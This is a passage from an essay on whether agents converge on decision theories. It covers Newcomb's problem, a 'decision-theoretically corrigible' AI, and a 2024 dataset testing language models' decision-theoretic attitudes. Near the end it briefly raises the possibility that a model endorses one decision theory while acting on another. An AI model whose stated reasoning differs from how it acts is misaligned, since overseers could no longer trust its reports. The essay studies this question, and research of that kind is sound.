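| 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first two agents belong to one class and converge given enough evidence, while the third belongs to another class. The participant guessed that decision theories would also form classes and that all actual minds might fall into just one, but was not confident of this and said that nobody had studied it.

The comparison is partly right. CDT, EDT and FDT agents that can rewrite themselves all cooperate with copies made later, so different starting points do lead to the same behaviour across a range of problems. But self-modification has no equivalent of the coin tosses. Two CDT agents that rewrote themselves at different times could share every later observation and still disagree. If agents instead revise their theories by argument, the arguments could serve the same purpose as the tosses, but only if the agents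 roughly agree on how strong each argument is. People who disagree about Newcomb's problem often disagree about the strength of the arguments too.

The same participant pointed out that values aren't simply a matter of choice either. Human minds contain only a partial representation of what they value. People need a great deal of reasoning to work out their values, and that reasoning uses their beliefs about evidence and decisions, so people who came to agree about those could end up with more similar values too. This weakens the contrast between values and priors, though less so for the idealised agents in the earlier cases, whose preferences are complete from the start.

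If decision theories are like values, designers can't count on intelligence to supply the right one. The commenter who made that comparison suggested that an AI could instead be "decision-theoretically corrigible". Such an AI would avoid acts that rely on decision theories people might not endorse on reflection, and would help people work out which ones they do endorse. The commenter had no opinion on whether this approach was more promising for decision theories than for values.

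In Newcomb's problem, such an AI would have an easy choice before the predictor studied it, because CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend committing to one box. The choice would be harder once the boxes were full. Causal decision theorists would then take both boxes and their opponents would take one, so either choice relies on a disputed theory. Walking away avoids the dispute, but by every theory it is worse than taking both boxes, which guarantees at least $1,000. The obvious solution would be to ask people to decide, but this would work only if they could agree and no rival took advantage of the delay.

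The two also disagreed about whether better theories would help forecast how AI systems will behave. The participant who compared decision theories with priors said that assuming CDT, as economists do, repeatedly led to bad predictions about coordination among many copies of an AI. The other answered that such forecasts require only facts about the decision theories AI systems will use, not a new theory that works in extreme cases. The first participant replied that even quite smart people still disagree about supposedly basic points, and that extreme cases are often easier to analyse than ordinary ones.

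### What language models choose

Researchers can observe how some actual AI systems reason about these problems by questioning language models. Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) wrote questions for this purpose in *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*. They expected interactions between AI agents to often resemble Newcomb's problem, because an agent may be dealing with another that reasons similarly. Some ways of reasoning about such cases could also make it easier for models to cooperate.

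The dataset separates capability questions from attitude questions. Capability questions, such as what EDT recommends in a given case, have an answer that all decision theorists would accept. Attitude questions, such as which option one ought to choose, are ones on which decision theorists disagree. A model could therefore apply CDT perfectly and still favour EDT, or favour EDT without being able to apply it.

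Oesterheld and colleagues put the questions to models from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Attitudes differed considerably between models but were consistent across question types. Models that did better on the capability questions also tended to be more favourable to EDT. Developers have since replaced these 2024 models with far more capable ones and changed how they train them to reason, so the findings are now historical.

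The correlation across models between capability and favouring EDT can't show whether better reasoning leads to EDT. The more capable models' training data may include more discussions of Newcomb's problem by people who take one box, or their developers may have trained them in ways that happened to favour cooperative answers. Human specialists, who presumably do well on capability questions too, mostly favour taking both boxes.

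The study doesn't show whether arguments change a model's decision theory, either. Oesterheld and colleagues tested simple changes to the prompt, but a model can change its answer in response to a prompt without weighing any reasons. A better test would record a model's answers to a range of problems, then give it good arguments for the opposing view and equally fluent arguments that contain a deliberate mistake. If both moved the model equally far, it would be responding to persuasion in general. If the good arguments moved it further, and the change carried over to problems they didn't mention, that would look more like philosophical revision. The test would also have to check what the model does when it has something to gain, since it might endorse one theory and act on another.

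Even if every current model favoured the same theory, this would be weak evidence that intelligent agents converge. Suppose there are two theories, each of ten models has a 60% chance of favouring the correct one, and all ten favour EDT. If they reached their views independently, their agreement would multiply the odds that EDT is correct by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and raise a 50% credence to 98%. If they all absorbed the view from the same text, they would count as one model, and their agreement would multiply the odds by only 1.5 and raise the credence to 60%.

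Real models fall between these extremes. They learn from overlapping collections of human writing, and developers often use similar methods to shape their answers. To test convergence better, researchers could train some models to favour CDT and others to favour EDT, then give them all the same arguments and plenty of time to consider them.
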